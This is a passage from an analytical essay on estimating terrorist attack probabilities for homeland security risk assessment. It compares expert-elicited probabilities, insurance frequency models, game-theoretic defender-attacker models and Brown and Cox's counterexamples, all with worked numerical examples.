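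The experts were also not a random sample of their field. The note cites work by six of them, including a paper that Keeney wrote with von Winterfeldt and one that Haimes wrote with Ezell. DHS concluded only that eliciting probabilities for terrorist decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. The poll supports that conclusion, but it is not evidence that the particular probabilities in the 2006 assessment were sound.

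### The probabilities implied by a budget

Another argument for stating attack probabilities is that anyone who spends money on security already acts on them. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, and a successful attack would cost $2 billion. If someone attempts the attack, the measure saves 0.25 × $2 billion, or $500 million, on average. Its break-even probability, the attack probability at which expected benefit equals cost, is 10/500, or 0.02 a year. An official who buys the measure for this benefit alone acts as if the attack probability were at least 0.02 a year.

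Now suppose she turns down a measure at a second site that would save as much per attempted attack but costs only $2 million, which gives it a break-even probability of 0.004. If she had the money and thought the measure wasn't worth its price, her two decisions are consistent only if an attack on the first site is more than five times as likely as one on the second. She may never have thought about that ratio, but once an analyst writes it down, someone who knows both sites can judge whether it is plausible and explain why.

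This is a strong argument for openness, but it yields bounds on the probability rather than estimates, and the bounds depend on what the official values. If she counts public fear and political damage, and puts the loss at $20 billion, the break-even probability of the first measure falls to 0.002. If half of the expected saving would reappear as attacks on other places, the break-even probability doubles. She may also have bought the measure because a law required it, or turned the other down because the money had run out. An outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell whether these were her reasons. The implied figure is inferred from her decisions, so it contains no information about the attackers beyond what she had when she made them.

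### How insurers model attack frequency

Insurers who sell terrorism cover traditionally let supply and demand set the price, according to Gordon Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, written soon after the 2001 attacks. Woo worked for Risk Management Solutions, a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers, so his papers show how such models work and what their makers claim for them. He compared the task to pricing earthquake insurance. An insurer needs only an estimate of how often a portfolio of Californian buildings will suffer a loss above a given size, which an analyst can provide even though nobody can predict California's next large earthquake.

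Governments react to attacks, so earthquake models cannot simply be reused for terrorism. Woo's simplest frequency model has two states, relaxed security and strict security. Under relaxed security, major attacks succeed at a rate of *U* a year. Each success triggers strict security, under which no major attack succeeds. Strict security lapses at a rate of *V* a year. Over the long run, security is relaxed for a fraction *V*/(*U* + *V*) of the time, so successful major attacks occur at a rate of *UV*/(*U* + *V*) a year.

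With *U* at 0.5 and *V* at 0.25, for example, a relaxed period lasts two years on average and a strict one lasts four, so a major attack succeeds about once in six years. If the government keeps strict security in place for twice as long, the interval grows to ten years. With *V* still at 0.25, raising the attackers' rate *U* tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, shortens the average interval only from 14 years to five, because a strict period follows each success. This result depends on the assumption that strict security always works, and Woo offered the two-state version only as an illustration.

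The output is a frequency of successful attacks, which combines the probability of an attack with its chance of success. To divide the risk among locations, Woo had terrorism experts rank cities in tiers and types of target in classes by their appeal to al-Qaeda. He then derived a formula in which the logarithm of a target's probability falls by a fixed amount with each step down either ranking. If the amount for cities is 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, each tier is about half as likely to be targeted as the tier above. He also used game theory to shift some of the probability to less attractive targets, because attackers expect the most attractive ones to be well defended.

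So insurers had models in which attackers respond to defences, at least on average, while the 2006 assessment was still using fixed probabilities. Woo (2005) gave an example of this response in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, a submission to Congress on the federal backstop for terrorism insurance. After the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, the United States spent several hundred million dollars protecting its embassies. In November 2003 bombers in Istanbul struck the British consulate and a British-based bank. By Woo's account, terrorists had also scouted the American embassy there, but its high security kept them from forming a plan. The case supports his claim that attackers look for softer targets, and it means that American spending may have raised the risk to a British building.

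The models still need numbers for *U*, *V* and the steps between tiers. Woo wrote that any such calculation "inevitably involves a number of subjective probability assignments", which he thought analysts should get from experts on international terrorism. The technical note for DHS reported that several modelling companies divided possible attacks by target, weapon and means of delivery, and also used expert judgement for the relative probabilities.

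The insurance market did not treat the results as settled. In his 2005 paper, Woo called terrorism risk assessment a "nascent branch" of the subject and noted that nobody had yet issued a catastrophe bond for terrorism in the United States. He thought that even an insurer confident in its figures might refuse to bear the most extreme losses without government support. An insurer can also tolerate errors that a regulator cannot, because it can cap its exposure in each city, add a margin to the premium and change the price next year. Companies' use of these models therefore shows that a rough attack frequency is commercially useful, but not that it is correct.

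### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Game theorists had argued about the same question two decades earlier. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows if a player treats an opponent's move like any other uncertain event, assigning probabilities to the possible moves and picking the action with the best expected result. As the philosopher Levi (1998) summarised their reasoning in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, no rule of rationality determines what probabilities a player should assign. Whether the opponent is rational, and what he wants and believes, are empirical questions, and the player should use all the available evidence to answer them. Two rational players can therefore end up outside a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

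Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be, that limits what each can sensibly believe about the other's move, and equilibrium theory can be used to derive those limits. He argued that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they are not fully rational.

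Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites. An attack on a guarded site fails, but an attack on an unguarded site costs her $300 million at A or $100 million at B. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and cannot see where the guard is. In equilibrium, she guards A three-quarters of the time, and he attacks A only a quarter of the time because it is usually guarded. Her expected loss is $75 million wherever he strikes. Harsanyi's reasoning thus gives a 0.25 probability that an attack, if one occurs, will be on A, without using any intelligence reports.

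Suppose her analysts have good evidence that this group is fixated on A, and put the probability at 0.6. Following Kadane and Larkey, she guards A every time and expects to lose 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million. This nearly halves her expected loss if the evidence is sound, but if it is wrong and the group attacks B, she loses $100 million. Guarding A every time beats the equilibrium strategy whenever the true probability of an attack on A is above 0.25, so the intelligence can be useful without being precise. But the equilibrium strategy protects her when she has misread the attacker, and an attacker who guesses that she relies on her analysts has a reason to mislead them.

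In a follow-up, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, Kadane and Larkey complained that researchers often mistake statements about how people should decide for statements about how they do. This complaint fits the Department's objection to the committee's models, in which terrorists reliably find the most damaging attack. In a later chapter, *Elicitation for games* (2011), Kadane, Levi and colleagues considered where a player's probabilities come from and concluded that eliciting them is exactly the same as eliciting probabilities for any other uncertainty.

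This gives DHS respectable theoretical grounds for asking experts what terrorists will do. It does not justify leaving the experts' answers unchanged when defences change, because such a change is evidence that Kadane and Larkey say a player should use.

### From a stated probability to a useful one

The arguments above show that a defender can state an attack probability without contradiction. But a consistent estimate can still be uninformed, since someone who knows nothing about ten sites can consistently give each a tenth of the probability. Even researchers who favour subjective probabilities find the probability of an attack hard to estimate. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes methods for assessing outcomes and preferences as mature, but calls the probability of the opponent's action the most difficult quantity to obtain in practice.

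Suppose an analyst is assessing the $10 million measure, which has a break-even probability of 0.02, and puts the probability of an attack at 0.01 a year. She then learns that a hostile group has been watching the site. She thinks such a report would turn up in 60 percent of years with an attack and 30 percent of years without one, so it doubles the odds. Her probability rises to just under 0.02, which makes the measure a close call. A colleague who started at 0.001 reaches 0.002 by the same calculation and rejects the measure. Both have used the report correctly, but they disagree because they started from different figures, and the report contains no information about which figure was right. The 60 and 30 percent are also guesses if few attacks have ever occurred.

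A measure that cost $500,000 and prevented the same loss would have a break-even probability of 0.001, and both analysts would buy it. So whether an estimate is informative enough depends on where the range of defensible figures lies relative to the break-even probability. Ezell and his co-authors are right that vague knowledge can justify action when the range falls clearly on one side. When the range straddles the break-even probability, a single number from the middle hides that the evidence does not settle the decision. A long record of scored forecasts might narrow the range, but major attacks are too rare to supply one quickly. Gerald Brown, a member of the Academies committee, and Louis Anthony Cox later argued that estimates of attack probability can mislead.

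Comparative judgements can guide spending, but on their own they can't show whether a risk meets a numerical limit. If specialists agree that one type of attack is ten times as likely as another, and equally costly measures would prevent equal losses from either, the money should go to the first. But suppose the limit for the second type is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the first type has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the second has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and meets the limit. If the first has a probability of 1 in 100, the second has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The specialists' ratio is correct in both cases, so applying the limit also requires an absolute probability, which Ezell and colleagues describe as very difficult to elicit.

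## The case for modelling the attacker's choice

The Academies committee wanted analysts to derive attack probabilities from a model of the attacker, which they could rerun whenever the defences changed. It attached three such models to its 2008 report, though the National Research Council cautioned that perhaps none of them would be adequate alone.

### A decision tree from the attacker's side

The Bioterrorist Decision Model keeps most of the Department's event tree. At each stage where the attacker chooses, it replaces the specialists' probabilities with the assumption that the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Chance events and the government's own actions keep their probabilities, because the attacker can't be sure of them in advance. The model leaves out the stages for how often groups begin attacks and whether they attack again.

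The analyst solves such a tree by working backwards from the end. Suppose an attack with agent X has a 0.2 chance of success and would kill 1,000 people, while one with agent Y has a 0.5 chance and would kill 600. The expected deaths are 200 for X and 300 for Y, so the attacker picks Y. The government then introduces screening that cuts Y's chance of success to 0.3 and its expected deaths to 180. The attacker switches to X, so the screening reduces expected deaths per attack by 100, from 300 to 200. An analyst who assumed the attacker would stay with Y would calculate a reduction of 120.

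The practical attraction was that the Department could keep much of its existing work and run the tree on commercial software.

### Defend, attack, respond

In a defender-attacker model, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defences and then picks the best attack. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, added a third stage in which the defender responds with whatever she has already bought, such as a stockpile of vaccine. They argued that spending on a national scale is too large to hide, so attackers will react to it. Their problem is:

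min over *w*, max over *x*, min over *y* of [ Σ *D*(*d*, *a*) · *w*(*d*) · *x*(*a*) − Σ *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*) · *x*(*a*) · *y*(*d*, *m*) ]

- *D*(*d*, *a*) is the expected damage from attack *a* under defence strategy *d*, before any response.
- *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*) is the amount by which response *m*, at full effort, reduces that damage.
- *w*(*d*) is 1 for the strategy the defender chooses and 0 for all others.
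- *x*(*a*) is the probability that the attacker chooses attack *a*. These probabilities sum to 1.
- *y*(*d*, *m*) is the fraction of full effort, from 0 to 1, that the defender puts into response *m*. It is zero unless she chose strategy *d*, and the resources that *d* provides limit it.

The three operators follow the order of play. The defender picks *w* to minimise the damage, knowing that the attacker will then pick *x* to maximise it and that she herself will finally pick *y* to reduce it again. With some algebra, the problem becomes a single minimisation, in which the defender looks for the strategy and responses that give the lowest ceiling on the damage from any attack on the list.

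In a small example from the paper, a budget of 3 buys a strategy that leaves these damages:

| Attack | Damage before response | Cut by response 1 | Cut by response 2 | Damage after half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the defender splits her effort equally between the two responses, the ceiling is 6.5, the lowest that any split gives. The attacker's best plan is to choose attack 2 or attack 3 with probability 0.5 each. The ceiling is 10 with no budget and 3.5 with a budget of 5, so officials can see how much each increase lowers it.

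The attack probabilities in this model are outputs, as the committee wanted, but they describe the mixture of attacks that would hurt the defender most and are not a forecast. Brown and colleagues still needed specialists to describe the attacker's resources and what each step of an attack would use up. They thought this was better than having specialists turn the same knowledge into a few standard probabilities, such as 0.2 for "not likely".

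The ceiling can also be too high. In the example, the defender has to choose her responses without knowing which attack has occurred. If she could identify it, she would use response 2 against attack 2 and response 1 against attack 3, and the worst damage would be 6. The problem is larger in the Department's full tree, where the two sides take many turns. To make that tree solvable, Brown and colleagues would merge stages and let each side divide its effort among options, which they acknowledged could considerably exaggerate the attacker's abilities.

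### A game with uncertain costs

Banks and Anderson presented the third model in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*. They considered four defences against smallpox that American officials had discussed in 2002, and three options for the attacker: no attack, one local attack, or coordinated attacks on several cities. Each of the 12 combinations has a cost to the defender, including the cost of the defence. Nobody knew these costs, so Banks and Anderson drew them at random from distributions based on informal interviews with experts. They generated 100 tables of costs and found the best defence for each.

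They did this with two rules. The minimax rule picks the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. The expected-cost rule needs a probability for each kind of attack under each defence, and the researchers supplied these probabilities themselves. With a stockpile alone, for example, they put the probability of no attack at 0.95, one attack at 0.04 and several attacks at 0.01.

| Defence | Wins under minimax | Wins under expected cost |
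|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 9 | 96 |
| Stockpile and disease surveillance | 24 | 2 |
| Both, and vaccinate key personnel | 26 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone in advance | 41 | 2 |

Banks and Anderson meant the exercise as a demonstration, with unvalidated costs, so it is not evidence for any vaccination policy. But the reversal shows that modelling the attacker's choice among attacks doesn't remove the need to ask whether he will attack at all. If an attack is unlikely, the defender will probably pay for the defence and never use it, which favours a cheap one. Under minimax, the 95 percent chance of no attack has no effect on the result.

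### How the rankings change

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, later compared the two approaches. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) modelled a bioterrorism problem in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses and the defender responds. They found that treating the attacker's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk.

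Modelling the attacker's choice of target can change which agent ranks as more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, agent P would kill 500 people at any of three targets, while agent Q would kill 900 at one target and 100 at each of the others. If the three targets are equally likely, P kills 500 people on average and Q about 367, so P ranks first. If the attacker picks the target where the agent would kill the most people, Q kills 900 and P still kills 500, so Q ranks first. Averaging over targets therefore understates the danger of an agent that is very harmful in only one setting.

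The underestimate arises because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If the attacker wants to maximise the same harm that the analyst is measuring, modelling the attack as the attacker's choice instead of a random event will either raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged. Parnell and colleagues used invented data, so their comparison shows how much the two methods' estimates can differ, but not which method better predicts how real attackers behave.

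Risk rankings from an ordinary event tree are also sensitive to the probabilities assigned to attackers and their choices. In *Risk Informed Investment Decisions for Bioterrorist Threats*, a student project with 180 invented scenarios, Guzman (2012) found that the highest-risk scenario involved Agent 1 under the original probabilities, but Agent 4 when she made all agents and all groups of attackers equally likely. She suggested using the equal probabilities for long-term research, because current intelligence about attackers may be out of date by the time a new technology is ready.

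### Concentrating or spreading the defences

A defender should also divide her budget differently depending on whether she faces chance or an attacker who chooses. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) considered a defender who divides a limited resource among several sites, where each unit reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. They found that she should concentrate the resource where each unit does the most good if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an attacker chooses the target.

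An example with two sites shows why. Without protection, a strike would cause a loss of 100 at the first site and 60 at the second. The defender has six units of protection, and each unit reduces the loss by 10 at the site where she puts it. If the hazard is a storm that hits the first site with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, each unit reduces the expected loss by 3 at the first site or 7 at the second, so she should put all six at the second.

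| Units at first and second site | Expected loss from the storm | Loss if an attacker picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 30 | 100 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 40 | 75 |
| 5 and 1 | 50 | 50 |

Putting all six units at the second site reduces the expected loss from the storm to 30, but an attacker who sees the defences will strike the first site and inflict a loss of 100. With five units at the first site and one at the second, an attack on either site would inflict a loss of 50, so the attacker's choice makes no difference. The middle row shows the units divided in proportion to each site's expected loss before protection. Golany and colleagues found that proportional allocation, though common, was not the best policy against either kind of hazard.

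Spreading the defences raises the expected loss from the storm from 30 to 50. A defender may not know which kind of hazard she faces. If *q* is the probability that she faces an attacker who sees the defences and picks the worse site, and the site that is hit is otherwise random, with the storm's probabilities, her expected loss from concentrating the defences is 100*q* + 30(1 − *q*). This exceeds the expected loss of 50 from spreading them when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. So in this example, she should spread her defences if *q* is above that threshold, even if she thinks a calculating attacker is less likely than not.

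### Uncertainty about the attacker's aims

The five-one split is best only if the attacker values the sites as the defender does. A group that cares about the second site for symbolic reasons would strike it anyway and inflict a loss of 50, whereas six units there would have reduced the loss to zero.

Adversarial risk analysis, which Banks helped to develop after the smallpox study, is a way to include this uncertainty. Since it doesn't assume common knowledge, the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals and beliefs:

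1. For each defence she might choose, she writes out the attacker's problem as he would see it: his options, how much he values each outcome and how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed.
2. She gives his values and beliefs probability distributions, and a computer finds his best option for many random draws from them. The share of draws in which he picks a given attack is her probability for that attack under that defence.
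3. She uses these probabilities to calculate her own expected loss under each defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest.

The defender of the two sites might think there is a 40 percent chance that the attacker sees the defences and wants to do the most damage, and a 60 percent chance that he wants the second site regardless. If she puts all six units at the second site, the probability of an attack there is 60 percent. If she puts all six at the first, that probability rises to 100 percent, because the damage-seeking attacker also prefers the second site, where he can inflict damage of 60 instead of 40.

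With these beliefs, concentrating on the second site gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 100, or 40, which is less than the 50 she would lose with the five-one split. If she reverses the percentages, the expected loss from concentrating rises to 60 and the split is better. The best defence depends on a judgement about the attacker's aims, but there is more evidence about aims than about an attack that nobody has tried. A group may publish its grievances and have a history of targets even if it has never attempted the attack in question.

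The method is harder to apply when the attacker can't see the defences. His choice then depends on his guess about what the defender has done, which depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on. The analyst has to stop after a step or two and rely on direct judgement, which is the kind of input the method was supposed to replace.

### What attackers know

DHS had objected that terrorists don't know which attack would do the most harm. The committee replied that planning for the worst is prudent. The National Research Council's chapter calls the three-stage optimisation "very conservative" and adds that this "is what good management does". It also notes that if terrorists are pursuing some other objective, the defender will fare better than the model predicts.

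That last point is correct for any given defence, because no attacker can do more damage than one who succeeds in maximising it. But the worst-case defence isn't necessarily the best one to buy. The group fixed on the second site inflicts 50 on a defender who prepared for the worst case and nothing on one who understood its aims. Preparing for an unlikely worst case uses money that could have reduced a more likely loss.

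DHS's objection to models of choice is stronger when the question is which biological agent to prepare for than when it is which site to guard. An attacker can often see which of two buildings has more guards, and Woo's account of the Istanbul bombings, in which terrorists passed over a well-protected American diplomatic mission, suggests that some attackers do look. But to know which of 28 biological agents would kill the most people, an attacker would have to solve a scientific problem that DHS said its own modellers had been unable to solve. If he picks an agent because it is familiar, a fixed probability may describe his choice fairly well, at least until he hears of a countermeasure against that agent.

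Poor knowledge of consequences is a problem for the defender too. If ten attacks would each kill 100 people, but errors have produced estimates between 50 and 150, the average estimate may be close to 100. A worst-case calculation, however, selects the estimate of 150 and directs money to an attack that is no worse than the others. Being conservative about the attacker's choice does not protect against this error. Brown and colleagues accepted that their model needs a damage estimate for every pair of defence and attack, and wrote that analysts who cannot supply one have "no business doing risk analysis". Banks and Anderson's repeated random tables partly address the problem by showing when several defences are nearly equal and which one ranks first depends on a guess.

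The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play terrorists with limited resources and information and try to win. These exercises can show which attacks people consider and what mistakes they make, so they are directly relevant to DHS's objection. The National Research Council described them as relatively inexpensive but noted that they reveal weaknesses without showing how to divide a budget among defences.

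The defender partly controls what attackers know. Brown and colleagues suggested that if her ability to respond doesn't change which attack is worst, she should advertise it to try to deter attackers. If she can respond unusually well to one attack, she may gain by keeping that secret, so that attackers choose the attack she handles best. This advice again assumes that attackers compare their options carefully.

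Ezell and von Winterfeldt complained more generally, in the letter that DHS attached to its reply, that the alternatives still had to prove their value in peer-reviewed publications and influential applications. Brown and colleagues could point to more than 100 studies of infrastructure by officers and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School, including work on electricity grids. Those studies show that analysts can build and solve such models for real systems. However, the effect of losing part of a grid can be calculated much more reliably than the effect of a biological attack. Solving a model also doesn't test its assumptions about how attackers behave.

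### From harm per attack to harm per year

Two of the committee's three models leave open how often attacks happen. The Bioterrorist Decision Model omits the stage for attack frequency, and in the three-stage optimisation the analyst may include that stage or leave it out. In the version that Brown and colleagues wrote out, the attacker's probabilities sum to 1 across the list of attacks, so an attack is certain and the result is a conditional risk. Adding "no attack" to the list would make no difference, because an attacker who wants the most damage would never choose an option that does none.

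To compare this with an annual limit, a regulator also needs the annual probability of an attack. Suppose the best available defence leaves an expected 650 deaths per attack, and the limit is an average of one death a year. The defence meets the limit only if the attack probability is below 1/650, or about 0.0015. If specialists can defend any probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the average could be anywhere from 0.065 to 6.5 deaths a year. Refining the model of how the attacker chooses among attacks won't narrow that range.

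Leaving out attack frequency can also distort comparisons between defences when one of them deters attackers. One defence might leave 650 deaths per attack and an attack probability of 0.002 a year, while another leaves 700 deaths per attack but looks formidable enough to cut the probability to 0.001. The first has the lower conditional risk but averages 1.3 deaths a year, compared with 0.7 for the second.

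An analyst can include the decision to attack in adversarial risk analysis by giving the attacker something to lose. The National Research Council's chapter suggests that even terrorists who are willing to die fear capture, so a higher chance of arrest could deter some of them. The model would then produce a probability that a given group attacks within the year. To turn that into an annual risk, the defender must also estimate how many such groups exist and how strongly they are motivated. If there are twice as many similar groups as she thinks, the risk is about twice as high. She can't learn how many groups there are by studying how a group chooses among targets.

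## The case that the defender's estimates mislead

The Academies committee's models mostly give the attacker the same information as the defender. A real attacker may know more than the defender, because he can study a target before deciding whether to strike. Gerald Brown, who sat on the committee, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that this advantage makes attack probabilities a poor guide to defence, even when well-trained, unbiased specialists supply them.

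### What the product leaves out

*Definition of Risk*, an undated training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, presents the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence as "a widely used approach". Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, took his examples from RAMCAP, a method for infrastructure owners. *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a page from CISA, the federal infrastructure security agency, describes the method as a seven-step process based on the same formula.

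One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a site is short of guards in half of all weeks. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 in those weeks and 0.1 in the others, so the average is 0.5. With an attack probability of 0.02 a year, the formula puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.01. But an attacker who watches the site will wait for a week when guards are short, so the true figure is 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018. At a second site with the same attack probability, the chance of success is 0.7 every week, which gives 0.014. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the second site as riskier.

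An analyst who knew about the watching could correct this by entering 0.9 instead of 0.5. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional distributions that capture such dependence, and still multiply them. It considered feedback a harder problem, such as when an attacker switches to the second site because the first has hired more guards.

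Cox also objected that the risks the formula gives for individual assets can't simply be added to get a total. For example, if two power lines supply a town and either can carry the full load, losing one costs nothing but losing both costs $10 million. An analyst who scores the lines one at a time gives each a consequence of zero, so the total risk is also zero. If the town instead needs both lines, each gets a consequence of $10 million, and adding the two counts the same blackout twice when an attack cuts both.

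Risk scores also don't show how to divide a budget. Three measures might prevent 40, 35 and 20 expected deaths if each were installed alone. If the first two stop mostly the same attackers, they might prevent only 45 together, while the first and third prevent 60. A defender who buys the two highest-scoring measures then gets the worse pair. In a comment on a system for ranking security measures at Navy facilities, Cox (2009) warned about any scoring system that ignores interdependent threats, uncertainties correlated across targets, and attackers' responses.

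His remaining complaint was that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and the National Research Council found good examples at the Department. One presentation used invented data for downtown Chicago, where improvements raised a security index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the presenters called this a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers could not tell whether that meant 31 percent fewer expected deaths, 31 percent lower losses or something else. They also pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20 percent, their order could reverse. For its grants, FEMA had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant and given consequence most of the weight, so its formula came close to ranking places by population.

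Cox recommended defender-attacker models like the one Brown and his colleagues had built, but he did not conclude that analysts should give up on probability. In *Game Theory and Risk Analysis* (Cox, 2009), he called the two fields "deeply complementary".

### Rankings that attackers can read

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) used a series of small counterexamples to dispute the claim by Ezell and colleagues that conditioning a probability on present knowledge works the same way for terrorism as for engineering.

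In one example, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out, so he chooses the third. Any ranking is therefore self-defeating, because the attacks the experts rank as most likely have a probability of zero.

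A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. If the attacker has little idea what will work, he may attempt whichever attack the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed. The forecast then comes true, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Both examples require the attacker to see the ranking, and the Department classified its 2006 assessment. A defender who knew the first attacker's rule could publish one ranking and privately expect an attack on the target ranked third. Published probabilities can sometimes remain correct when a published ranking can't. If an attacker strikes whichever of two sites has the lower published probability, a forecast of 0.3 and 0.7 leads him to the site that the forecast called less likely. A forecast of 0.5 for each gives him no reason to prefer either, and it is correct if he then tosses a coin. The examples show that publishing a forecast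 can change the outcome, which reactor analysts never had to consider, but they don't show that every public forecast must fail.

Brown and Cox's next example applies even if the attacker knows nothing about the analysis. His chance of success varies from day to day, and he attacks only when it reaches a threshold. If it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 each day, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time. One with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot work out the probability of success given an attack without also knowing how patient the attacker is.

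### Why the safer target can look more vulnerable

Secrecy does not help in the paper's other examples. In one, the defender has good records of past attacks of two types, A and B, but can improve her defences against only one type. She does not know that some of the attackers were well trained and others were not.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
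| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Strong attackers succeed more often with B than with A, and so do weak ones. But the defender sees only the totals in the bottom row, where she looks about four times as vulnerable to A as to B. This happens because strong attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and hardly any of the type B attacks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

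If she trusts the totals, she will strengthen her defences against A and accept that some attackers will switch to B. In the extreme case where all of them switch, she would expect from the bottom row that the overall share of successful attacks would fall from 29 percent to 11 percent. But if each group keeps its own success rate for B, the share rises to 49 percent. Brown and Cox conclude that the vulnerability figure reflects how attackers used their best people in the past and does not show which attack is easier.

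The example is less decisive than it looks, because the figure of 91 percent rests on 11 attacks and strong attackers may have tried type B only when conditions were unusually good. If so, their success rate would fall once they used it routinely, and the example repeats, for strong attackers, the error of treating a past success rate as a fixed property of the target. The example also doesn't explain why strong attackers who knew that B was easier chose A in 1,000 of 1,011 cases.

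Pooled records can mislead engineers too. A good make of pump may fail more often than a poor one if operators install it in the harshest conditions. An engineer who discovers this can correct for it. Unlike pumps, attackers move in response to the correction, so the defender has to know both who carried out the past attacks and where those people will go next.

### An attacker who does research first

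In the paper's most instructive example, an attacker must choose between attack A, which has a 0.3 chance of success, and attack B, which has a 0.6 chance. Both sides know these probabilities, and the attacker wants only to succeed. A successful attack on an undefended target kills one million people. The defender can concentrate her budget on one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

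If the attacker has to decide on these figures alone, he picks B. Defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 0.6 chance that it would, in which case he carries out B and succeeds. There is a 0.4 chance that it would not, in which case he tries A, which still has a 0.3 chance of success. Defending against B alone saves 540,000 expected lives, as before. Splitting saves 0.6 × 800,000 when he uses B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when he falls back on A, for a total of 576,000. Splitting is now the better defence, although the targets and the defender's knowledge of them have not changed.

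Research matters to the attacker only if it can change what he does. Suppose he could find out whether B's chance of success is 0.8 or 0.4, and whether A's is 0.35 or 0.25. B is the better choice whatever he learns, so the research is no use to him and the defender can ignore it. Brown and Cox take some comfort from this, because a defender who only partly understands the attacker may already know enough to choose the best defence.

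In a third case, the attacker can research both attacks. He uses A if it would work (probability 0.3), uses B if only B would work (0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42), and otherwise doesn't attack. The paper mistakenly describes this as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, because it is the only one in which there may be no attack. The chance of an attempt falls from 1 to 0.72, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72, because he calls off only attacks that would have failed. Without any defences, expected deaths rise from 600,000 to 720,000. Publicising strong defences may still deter attackers, as the paper goes on to suggest, but this example doesn't support that.

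### Uncertainty sets and the worst case

A defender who doesn't know what research the attacker can do cannot settle on one probability for each attack. In the paper's three cases, the probability of attack A is 0 with no research, 0.4 with research on B, and 0.3 with research on both. (The authors' summary lists the values as "0.3, 0.4, or 1", but 1 is the probability of B with no research.) The authors call the range of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows an "uncertainty set".

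They recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss over the whole set is smallest. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Defend A alone | Defend B alone | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| A and B | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

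Splitting has the best worst case, so it is the minimax choice. It would remain so even if she could rule out research on both attacks, since 144,000 is less than 180,000.

The minimax rule is cautious. If the attacker can't do any research, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending against B. A defender might instead minimize her largest regret, where regret is the amount by which her choice falls short of the best one in each case. If she considers only the top two rows, her largest regret is 36,000 for defending against B and 60,000 for splitting, so she would defend against B. Adding the third row raises the largest regret for defending against B to 198,000, and she would then split under either rule. Which choice counts as robust therefore depends on the rule and on which cases are included.

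Deciding which cases belong on the list is harder. The paper's list omits an attacker who can research only A. He uses A with probability 0.3 and tries B with probability 0.7. The omission does no harm here because expected deaths are the same as when he can research both. In a real assessment, an overlooked case might be worse than every case on the list.

With an uncertainty set, a regulator can also apply a limit without a single agreed probability. Suppose a rule allowed at most 150,000 expected deaths from an attacker of this kind. Splitting would comply in every row of the table, while defending against B would comply only if the attacker could do no research. These figures are conditional on an attack, so a limit on annual deaths would also need a range for the attack probability.

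### The Bayesian reply

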